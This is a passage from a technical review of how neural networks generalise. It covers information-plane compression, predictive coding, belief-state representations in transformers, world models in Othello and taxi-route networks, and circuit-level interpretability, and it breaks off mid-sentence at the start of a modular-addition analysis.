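Networks whose activations can only be 0 or 1 avoid the need for arbitrary bins. A layer of ten such units has 1,024 possible patterns and holds at most ten bits. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 of these networks on four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured only small layers, because 10,000 test images give reliable estimates only up to about ten units. In much wider layers, almost every image produces its own pattern, and the estimate settles at log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whatever the true value is.

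Most experiments showed compression, with I(X;Z) ending at least 25% below its peak. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, the last hidden layer kept only slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the input, roughly enough to identify the digit.

But compression was not reliably associated with better performance. Nothnagel and Geiger varied the weight decay and calculated the rank correlation between I(X;Z) and accuracy on held-out images for 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. The correlations ranged from −0.76 to +0.86. Less information was associated with significantly lower accuracy in 12 of the 19 combinations and with significantly higher accuracy in only four. A representation can lose information by dropping irrelevant detail or by dropping what the task needs, and I(X;Z) alone does not distinguish the two.

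### Language models

The strongest recent support for the two-phase claim comes from language models. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo2, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They compared the direction of each activation vector with a set of random directions, gave each random direction a share of the vector, with larger shares for closer matches, and calculated entropies from those shares. This method is a smoother form of binning and takes little enough compute to use on large models.

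In the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, information about the next token rose first. Information about the current token then slowly fell, starting around when the loss began to level off. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase but did not compress much afterwards. Conklin and colleagues also calculated the ratio of next-token information to current-token information in 47 open models from six families. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks.

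The pattern is notable because these models are so unlike the original tanh networks, but it doesn't establish that discarding information causes generalisation. The 47 models also differ in their data and training methods, and benchmark scores don't measure the generalisation gap. Conklin and colleagues say their estimates are useful for comparing models but do not give the true entropy. They also found that in better models, a smaller share of the information is about the current token and a larger share is about the few tokens before it. Some of the apparent loss of information may therefore be a shift from representing single words to representing words in context.

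The transformer's design also makes information harder to discard. Its residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that these connections tend to inhibit compression and cites evidence that even late layers hold rich information about the input.

Other researchers look for compression from layer to layer in a trained model. *Layer by Layer* (2025) links the strong performance of middle layers on other tasks to their balance between compressing information and keeping what is useful. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that the middle layers are the most compressed, with the lowest entropy. However, the representations separate meanings cleanly, without interference from shared words, only in later layers, where entropy is rising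 again.

### What is left of the claim

Networks learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a task in which 30 inputs affected the answer and 70 were noise. Information about the noise inputs rose briefly and then fell, while information about the useful ones increased. Total information about the inputs showed no compression, and the network discarded the noise while it was fitting the data, not in a later phase.

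This supports the idea behind the bottleneck but not a separate compression phase that produces generalisation. Discarding noise helps because later layers cannot fit accidental details that no longer reach them. But the network has to learn from a limited sample which details are noise, and the lookup table shows that an encoder can get this wrong even when its representation looks ideal. Whether the encoder's choice holds for new inputs depends on how much of the training set it has memorised, which is a matter of how complex its weights are.

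## Does the brain's predictive processing explain generalisation in artificial networks?

Predictive processing, the neuroscience counterpart of the prediction account, holds that brains work by predicting their input. If brains generalise well because they learn by predicting, artificial networks might generalise well for the same reason.

### From visual cortex to free energy

*Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (Stenlund, 2025) traces predictive processing to Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed in 1867 that perception is unconscious inference. Its best-known modern version is a model of visual cortex that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. Each level of the model predicts the activity of the level below, and only the prediction errors travel back up. The model explained why some neurons respond strongly to a short line but weakly to one that extends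 beyond their small part of the image. Lines in natural images tend to be long, so the higher level predicts a long line well and leaves little error to signal.

Karl Friston later generalised the theory into the free-energy principle, which holds that organisms perceive and act so as to minimise an upper bound on surprise. The surprise of an input x is log(1/p(x)), its code length under the organism's model of the world. Calculating it exactly requires a sum over every possible hidden cause z of the input, which is usually infeasible. The variational free energy F replaces that sum with a belief q(z) about the causes:

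F = KL(q(z)‖p(z)) − E_q[log p(x|z)]

The first term, complexity, measures how far the belief q(z) has moved from the prior p(z). The second, accuracy, measures how well the believed causes predict the input. F is never below the surprise and equals it when q(z) is the belief that Bayes' rule gives.

Suppose a driver sees a dark shape on the road that is a cat with prior probability 1/4 and a bag with probability 3/4. A cat would look like this with probability 0.8, and a bag with probability 0.1. If the driver becomes certain that it is a cat, complexity is 2 bits and inaccuracy is 0.32 bits, for a total of 2.32. If the driver keeps the prior belief, complexity is zero and inaccuracy is 2.57 bits. Bayes' rule gives a 73% probability of a cat, with 0.72 bits of complexity and 1.14 bits of inaccuracy. The total, 1.86 bits, equals the surprise of seeing the shape.

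The two terms match the two parts of a description length. The complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the causes, and the negative of the accuracy is the number needed to describe the input given those causes. But the causes here are temporary states of the network, not its weights, which makes a large difference to generalisation. A model could have 50,000 equally likely hidden causes, each storing an exact copy of a different training image. The free energy of every training image would be only log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, yet the model could not account for a new image.

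Friston's framework can also include beliefs about the weights. This adds a second Kullback–Leibler divergence, which makes the total a variational code length like the one Blier and Ollivier calculated. The added term penalises memorisation, but for the reason the compression account already gives. Researchers generally leave it out when they train predictive coding networks.

### One update, step by step

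A predictive coding network replaces the belief q(z) with a single best guess for each hidden activity. If prediction errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, minimising free energy then means minimising a sum of squared errors, called the energy:

E = ½ Σₖ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²

Here hₖ is the activity of layer k, and fₖ(hₖ₋₁) is the prediction that the layer before it makes. In Rao and Ballard's model, predictions run from abstract levels down to the image. For classification, researchers usually run them from the image to the label, so that the network resembles an ordinary one. Training on one example has three steps:

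1. The input passes forward through the network, and each layer takes the value predicted for it. The output layer is then fixed at the correct answer, so all the error is at the output.
2. The weights stay fixed while the hidden activities change to reduce the energy. Each activity moves towards a value that better predicts the next layer, but its own prediction error holds it back.
3. Once the activities settle, each weight changes in proportion to the error at its output end multiplied by the activity at its input end.

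For example, suppose a linear network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1, the weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and the correct answer is 7. The forward pass gives a hidden activity of 1 and an output of 2, so the output error is 5 and the energy is 12.5. With a step size of 0.1, the hidden activity moves from 1 to 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on towards 3. At 3, the hidden error is 3 − 1 = 2, the output error is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, and the energy is 2.5.

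Ordinary networks use backpropagation, which calculates the gradient of the loss by passing the output error backwards through the weights. This does not change the activities. The table compares the weight changes for a learning rate η.

| | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity used | 1 | 3 |
| Error at the output | 5 | 1 |
| Error at the hidden unit | 10 | 2 |
| Change in w₁ | 10η | 2η |
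| Change in w₂ | 5η | 3η |

The relative sizes of the weight changes matter more than their overall size, because engineers tune the learning rate separately for each method. Backpropagation changes w₁ twice as much as w₂, while predictive coding changes w₂ more. Neuroscientists consider predictive coding more plausible for a brain than backpropagation because each change needs only information from neighbouring layers.

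### When the two methods agree

*An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) showed that predictive coding and backpropagation can give nearly the same weight changes. One way is to pull the output only slightly towards the correct answer. In the example, a pull of strength 0.01 gives changes that, divided by 0.01, are 9.5η and 5.2η, close to backpropagation's 10η and 5η. The agreement becomes exact as the pull approaches zero.

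Width has a similar effect. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, studied linear networks whose activities settle fully. With one hidden layer and one output, the settled energy is

E = loss / (1 + ‖w‖²)

where w stands for the output weights. In the example, this is 12.5/(1 + 4) = 2.5. Predictive coding therefore follows the gradient of a rescaled loss. If engineers scale the weights so that wide networks train stably and learn features, the divisor approaches 1 as width increases. The relative difference between the two gradients then shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. Innocenti and colleagues also found close agreement in wide nonlinear networks, including small transformers, provided the activities had enough steps to settle.

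### When settling first helps

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that predictive coding's difference from backpropagation is an advantage. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the connections behind the wrong expectation, including those shared with the correct one, so the bear will also expect the smell less next time. In predictive coding, the shared hidden activity settles to a lower value before the weights change. This makes the smell prediction too low, and the weight update compensates by strengthening the connection to smell.

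In one set of experiments, predictive coding learned better than backpropagation when the training set was small or when the weights changed after every example. It forgot less when training alternated between two sets of clothing categories, and adapted faster when the meanings of some labels kept changing. It also did better on three simple reinforcement learning tasks.

Many of these comparisons used test error averaged over the whole of training, which rewards fast learning as well as a good final result. With one example per update, predictive coding also reached a lower minimum test error, so the benefit was not only speed. The survey *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (2024) links the advantages to settling's use of information about the curvature of the loss. But Innocenti's thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), reports that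 researchers have not observed the advantages consistently. Theory has shown a clear gain in speed only for networks that are deeper than they are wide, and these become unstable as they grow.

### Deeper networks and larger datasets

Depth is a particular problem for predictive coding because the error starts at the output and moves back one layer per settling step. Each step multiplies the error by the activity step size, so with a step size of 0.1, the first signal to reach a layer ten layers back is about ten billion times weaker.

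In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) rescaled the weights to keep activities stable and trained networks with up to 128 layers. These reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. However, the networks' residual connections let information bypass layers. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) argue in *Error Highways* that many of the middle layers therefore hardly learned anything.

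Fixed random connections replaced the residual connections and carried the output error directly to hidden layers at every settling step. Ordinary predictive coding's accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.8% with four layers to 13.4% with 32, which is close to guessing. With the random connections, a 128-layer network reached 95.8%, compared with 95.0% for backpropagation. Backpropagation did better on Fashion-MNIST, with 85.6% against 82.1%. Very deep networks without residual connections are also hard to train with backpropagation.

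*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports the largest result so far, from a ten-layer network trained on all 1.28 million full-size ImageNet training images. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for backpropagation. The method pulls the output slightly, once towards the correct answer and once away from it, and compares the states the network settles into. Because the pulls are small, the weight changes are close to backpropagation's. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, this method did significantly better than the more usual method of forcing the output towards the answer, partly because it allowed a better loss function. The best evidence that predictive coding can scale therefore comes from a version with few of its usual differences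 from backpropagation.

Backpropagation is also much faster on current hardware. In *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization*, Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) count the matrix multiplications that must run in sequence. A ten-layer network needs 19 per update with backpropagation and about 100 with predictive coding at a typical number of settling steps. Starting the activities from their average settled values for the same class made training up to five times faster. For language, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists no result from a predictive coding network. Innocenti and colleagues trained their small transformers for only 100 updates, to compare gradients. Their deepest networks needed up to 100,000 steps to settle.

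### Does similarity to the brain support the theory?

Further evidence comes from comparing network activations with brain recordings. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. Models that predicted the next word better also matched the recordings more closely, while their scores on other language tasks showed no such relation. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King reported a similar link in 2022. One interpretation is that brains and language models are both optimised to predict what comes next.

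Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth replied that a model may match the brain because it has learned rich features of language, which would be useful for many purposes besides prediction. They found that the layers of a language model that best predicted the next word were not the ones that best matched the brain. Vision provides similar counterevidence, since ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are among the best models of responses in visual cortex but were trained to label photographs, not to predict future input.

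Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, built networks in which each level learns from video to predict its own future input. The training blocks error signals from passing between levels. They compared how well these networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt matched brain scans from seven visual regions in people viewing 515 images. The predictive network matched the scans significantly better in 7 of the 14 comparisons and worse in none.

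This shows that learning within separate levels can produce brain-like representations, but the results from the other versions make it hard to credit predictive coding in particular. Two versions that let error signals pass between levels also did well, winning 16 of 28 comparisons and losing two. Two versions closer to Rao and Ballard's model, which subtract each prediction from the input, won only two of 28 and lost 21.

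### Prediction as a result of learning to perceive

Signs of prediction in the brain do not show that the brain learns by predicting. In *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, Gupta and Tabas (2026) trained recurrent networks to remove noise from pieces by Bach. Recurrent networks carry information from one time step to the next. At each step, the networks had to output which of 12 pitch classes were sounding, and training did not reward them for predicting the next notes. Gupta and Tabas then froze the networks and trained a simple linear readout to predict the next notes from their activations.

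The notes had values of 0 or 1, and the noise had a standard deviation σ between 0.001 and 2. For σ between 0.15 and 0.4, the readout predicted better than a comparison model that received the current notes without noise. In this range, the networks' activity also changed more when the next notes were less predictable, a pattern that neuroscientists often treat as a sign of predictive coding. With less noise, the current input was enough to identify the notes, so earlier notes helped little. With more noise, the networks had too little reliable information to learn the patterns in the music.

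The upper limit of 0.4 depends partly on which model the networks are compared with. Above a noise level of 0.6, even a network trained specifically to predict did worse than the model that saw clean notes. The networks trained to remove noise kept an advantage at higher noise levels when compared with a model that saw the same noisy input.

The experiment shows that a system can learn to predict because prediction helps it interpret ambiguous input, even if it was not trained to predict. Finding predictions or error signals in a brain therefore does not reveal what trained it. The result also suggests that the usefulness of prediction depends on the task.

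### A theory of how learning is carried out

After training, a predictive coding network of the kind that classifies images computes the same function as an ordinary network with the same weights, because a single forward pass brings the energy to zero when no answer is fixed at the output. The network can therefore represent everything an ordinary network can, including functions that memorise random labels. A perfect fit to random labels also gives zero energy during training, so the energy is no lower for a solution that generalises than for one that memorises.

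The learning rule could still influence which solution training finds, just as the choice of optimiser can. Song and colleagues' results with small datasets suggest it sometimes does, but Kerjan and colleagues found almost no effect with their version of the rule. On low-resolution ImageNet, switching from squared error to cross-entropy lowered the test error from about 71% to 60%, while switching between backpropagation and their method changed it by at most 0.2 points. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (Millidge and Bogacz, 2022) reports that predictive coding still generalises competitively when it does not approximate backpropagation, but that there is little theory of how it behaves.

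Predictive coding is mainly a theory of how a brain or machine could learn using local signals. The part of predictive processing that might explain generalisation is the claim that good predictions require a model of what causes the input. That claim does not depend on the learning rule, so it applies equally to a language model trained by backpropagation to predict the next token.

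## Does learning to predict force a network to model what produced its data?

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token accurately. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a model can't do this well without understanding the reality behind the text. If so, the model might use that understanding on inputs unlike its training data. Computational mechanics, a theory of the limits of prediction, makes Sutskever's claim precise.

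### What the best possible predictor must track

A hidden Markov model is a simple data source with several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities that depend on its current state. An observer sees only the tokens. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Nothing else about the past improves predictions, so the best possible predictor can discard the rest.

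Suppose a machine has two hidden states. State A gives heads with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.5. After each toss, the machine stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who starts with even odds sees one head:

1. Bayes' rule raises the probability that A produced the toss to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25) = 0.643.
2. The machine may then switch, so the probability that it is now in A is 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.1 = 0.614.
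3. The next toss is heads with probability 0.614 × 0.9 + 0.386 × 0.5 = 0.746, or about 0.75.

For any hidden Markov model, the update after a token x is

b′ = bT(x) / (sum of the entries of bT(x))

where b is the list of current probabilities, and row i, column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The order of the tokens matters. In the example, the probability of another head is 0.62 after a head and then a tail, but 0.65 after a tail and then a head. A network that only counted heads would therefore predict less well than possible.

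A belief state can also contain information that has no effect on the next prediction. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. If an observer joins at an unknown point and sees "01", the next token is the random bit and the one after it is certain to be 0. If the observer sees "10" instead, the next token is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 3/4. An observer who treated the two histories alike would make worse predictions one step later. Training on the next token can therefore reward a network for keeping information about the more distant future.

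A recurrent network carries all its information about the past in its current activations, so the best possible one must represent the belief state there. Shai and colleagues say the implication for transformers is much less obvious. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens and recover information it did not carry forward.

The argument is also limited because infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same data, and even perfect prediction cannot identify which one did. A predictor can learn at most which histories lead to different futures.

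The argument also assumes a network that predicts new sequences as well as possible, and such a network has already generalised. A network could minimise its loss on a finite training set by memorising the sequences, and its belief state would then be about which training sequence it was reading. So the argument cannot explain why networks do well on new data from the same source. At best, it explains why a network that does so might also cope with data from a different source.

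### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the source is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points for the correct beliefs after all possible token sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. At each position in the text, a transformer has a residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. In this network it was 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from those numbers to the correct beliefs, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal.

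A flexible enough map could produce a pattern that the network does not contain, so the researchers ran several controls. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about equally well on the other 80%. The fractal also became clearer as training progressed. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how a transformer builds this fractal. It reports that attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, with less weight on distant ones. This produces a different fractal partway through the network, and only the final output matches the correct beliefs.

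In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so an accurate predictor would have to contain it in some form. A better test uses a source that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The belief states could be read from all the layers together, but not from any single layer.

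Another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Optimal prediction therefore does not require a linear representation. Trained networks have one because of how they are trained, and the theory does not predict this.

### Several hidden causes at once

Most data depend on many hidden variables. Five independent sources with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief about all of them together takes 242 numbers. A separate belief about each source takes two numbers, or ten in total. Separate beliefs lose no information as long as the sources remain independent given the observed tokens.

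In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such sources. They gave each combination of outputs its own token, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. Training reduced the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations from about 100 to 11, even though the network had room for more.

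Replacing some tokens with random ones made the beliefs about the five sources depend on one another, so tracking each source separately made predictions somewhat less accurate. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded and recovered the lost accuracy. This is a form of simplicity bias, since the networks first learned a compact description and added detail only when training continued to favour it.

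These results do not show that networks use the beliefs to make predictions. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested this with data from two simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. They replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief it would have had after a different history. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer would predict from the new belief. Such edits worked less well for some other data sources. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents responding to each other, so a network having a separate belief for each agent is not evidence that two agents produced the data.

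### Belief states in language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models without training them further. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 small hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear maps recovered the belief states from the activations with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Changing the belief at the last ten positions also shifted the language models' predictions towards those that fit the new belief.

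R² was also surprisingly high for most kinds of source when each letter depended only on the one before it, so some of the high values have a simpler cause. The models' outputs were less impressive than their activations. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the activations contain information about the hidden state that the outputs reflect imperfectly.

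Strings of letters are also very different from ordinary text, whose hidden variables nobody can list. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known one by pushing a language model's activations in one of eight directions as it wrote, which subtly changed its choice of words. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A smaller transformer trained on the text learned to track the active direction, with an R² of 0.49 against the ideal belief. But a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the wording, and only 0.08 from learning how the direction moves.

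Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in a language model reading ordinary web text. Five of the 13 promising groups of features predicted the next token better than any single feature did. The strongest candidate seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. But its advantage disappeared for inputs between the extremes, where a belief state should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

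### The board inside an Othello network

In a board game, the moves so far determine the position exactly, so an ideal observer's belief state is the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board or the rules. In Othello, a move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a square can change colour many times. The network's top prediction is legal in 99.94% of positions.

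The researchers trained probes, small models that read a particular fact from a network's activations. Nonlinear probes identified whether a square was black, white or empty with up to 98% accuracy, but linear probes reached only 76 to 79%. The nonlinear probes may therefore have been computing the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. The researchers found evidence against this when they edited the activations to change a disc, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

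*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. With these labels, linear probes were highly accurate. The labels suit the task because they make the rules the same for both players.

High probe accuracy can exaggerate what a network has computed, because some squares can be labelled correctly without tracking which discs have been flipped. A square that nobody has played on is empty, and a disc placed on the last move still has its original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with predictions that ignore all flips. The evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the board is strongest when discs are labelled as the current player's or the opponent's.

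A network can represent the board in its activations without using it for a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each Othello board a random label and fine-tuned networks on a few examples. A network that relied on the board would give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On this measure, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The pretrained networks were also more likely to confuse different boards if the same moves were legal on both. They seemed to generalise from the list of legal moves, which their original training had rewarded directly.

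### Why nearly perfect predictions are not enough

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. They proved that if a model accepts exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence, it also accepts exactly the legal sequences, and in that sense has recovered the rules. But a model that is almost always right about the next tokens may have recovered none of the rules.

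"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board. But a move is illegal only if its column is full, so with 1,000 rows the model still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. The three training sets contained shortest routes, slightly varied shortest routes, and random walks. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and probes could usually read the taxi's location from the activations.

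Two stricter tests gave worse results. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test checks whether the model recognises continuations that are legal in only one of two different situations. The last column of the table gives the share of valid routes when the researchers replaced 10% of turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

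| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location read correctly | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Varied shortest | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, at least 96% of each model's routes were valid. The random-walk model handled detours much better than the others, but only 51% of its routes were valid when Vafa and colleagues forced detours at 75% of turns. When they reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map contained streets with impossible directions. They concluded that the model was far from having learned the real map.

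### A good map used badly

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model and found a faithful map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. For 89% of the legal moves they tested, a linear probe also found the intersection that the move leads to. In 200 tests, they changed the model's representation of a taxi's location to another intersection one move from its destination. The model then chose the right move from the new location 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections.

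The model's errors came mostly from losing track of its position on this map. It represents over 4,500 intersections as directions in its activations, and these directions mostly lie in a space of about 244 dimensions, so they overlap. This is called superposition. When the signal for the true location is weak, the model can represent a wrong location instead. Many of these mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions. If the taxi can turn north or east at both the true and the mistaken intersection, its next move will still be legal.

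The signal became weak in situations that were rare in training, when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves but was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. This helps explain how a network can predict accurately yet behave in an apparently incoherent way. An error that adds a whole bit to the loss in 0.1% of cases raises the average loss by only 0.001 bits, so training does little to correct it.

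When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location after every move, successful routes in a detour test rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support their explanation, but many of the failures remained. In the models trained on shortest routes, no more than about 17% of intersections could be reliably identified, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still holds for those models. A shortest-route dataset contains few of the wrong turns and loops that would make a full map useful for prediction.

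Changing the training objective can also improve the map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training a transformer to predict its own next activations as well as the next token. In a smaller taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues tested, this let a probe find the destination of 95% of moves, up from 82%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores when models learn to predict several tokens ahead. An ideal next-token predictor would gain nothing from these additions, so the improvements indicate how far trained networks are from the ideal.

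### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025) also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found a different, nonsensical law in its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of these laws did not include distance. The same program found the correct law when applied to a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

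The force test requires more than good prediction does. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so even an ideal predictor of positions would have little use for the planet's mass, which it would need to calculate the force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as any others. Even after training, the network had only a rough map of space, on which a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud.

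Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, in a simpler simulation with one planet and a fixed sun. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to tolerate its own small errors. What it learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape and orientation of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

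The first network resembles Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Isaac Newton's explanation of them by a force. The first network made more accurate long-range predictions because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

The optimal-prediction argument gives no reason to prefer either description. With a fixed sun, you can calculate a planet's ellipse and its place and direction on it from its position and velocity, and vice versa, so both descriptions contain everything needed to predict the orbit. If a second sun entered the system, the orbit would no longer be an ellipse, but you could still calculate the planet's path by adding the forces from the two suns. Liu and colleagues suspect that networks need a description based on forces to generalise far beyond their training data, but they have not tested this.

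## What is a circuit, and how does one give right answers on new inputs?

Probes can find a representation of a game board or a street map in a network's activations, but they don't show how the network gets from that representation to an answer. The circuit account tries to explain this by tracing the computation through the weights.

### Features and circuits

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's units. Often the feature is just one unit. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

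One unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its inputs include units in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The layer applies the same weights to every small patch of the image, and each weight belongs to a position within the patch. Window detectors excite the car unit from the top of the patch and wheel detectors from the bottom, so the unit responds to windows above wheels wherever they appear in the image. It can recognise a car in a photograph the network has never processed because its weights encode an arrangement of parts rather than a stored picture.

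In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. This is superposition, which also occurred in the taxi network. It saves units and causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, but it makes circuits harder to read. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well.

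### Testing a circuit

A unit can respond to cars without causing the network to answer "car", so researchers change the unit and see whether the answer changes. When Olah and his team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. They also wrote the weights for hundreds of units by hand, following their account of how the network detects curves, and the handwritten version behaved much like the original.

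The usual test is ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a different input. If copying an activation from a photograph of a car makes the network answer "car" for a photograph of a dog, that activation carries the relevant information. Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis about a circuit by swapping activations between inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis and checking that the network still behaves as before.

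These tests can be misleading. Suppose two units both detect cars and the network answers "car" if either is active. Removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so each looks unimportant. *Where Grokking Happens* (Yang, 2026) avoids this problem in small transformers by testing every combination of components. The choice of replacement values can also distort the results. Zeros and averages can put a network into a state that no real input produces. Activations from another input can do the same, because the rest of the network is still processing the original one.

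### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known complete analysis concerns modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a number p. Clock hours add modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking, or delayed generalisation, in small transformers trained on such tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one of these networks computes its answers.

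Their transformer had one layer and added numbers modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and they trained it on 30% of them. It eventually answered almost all the other pairs correctly. For each of a few frequencies k, the network does the following:

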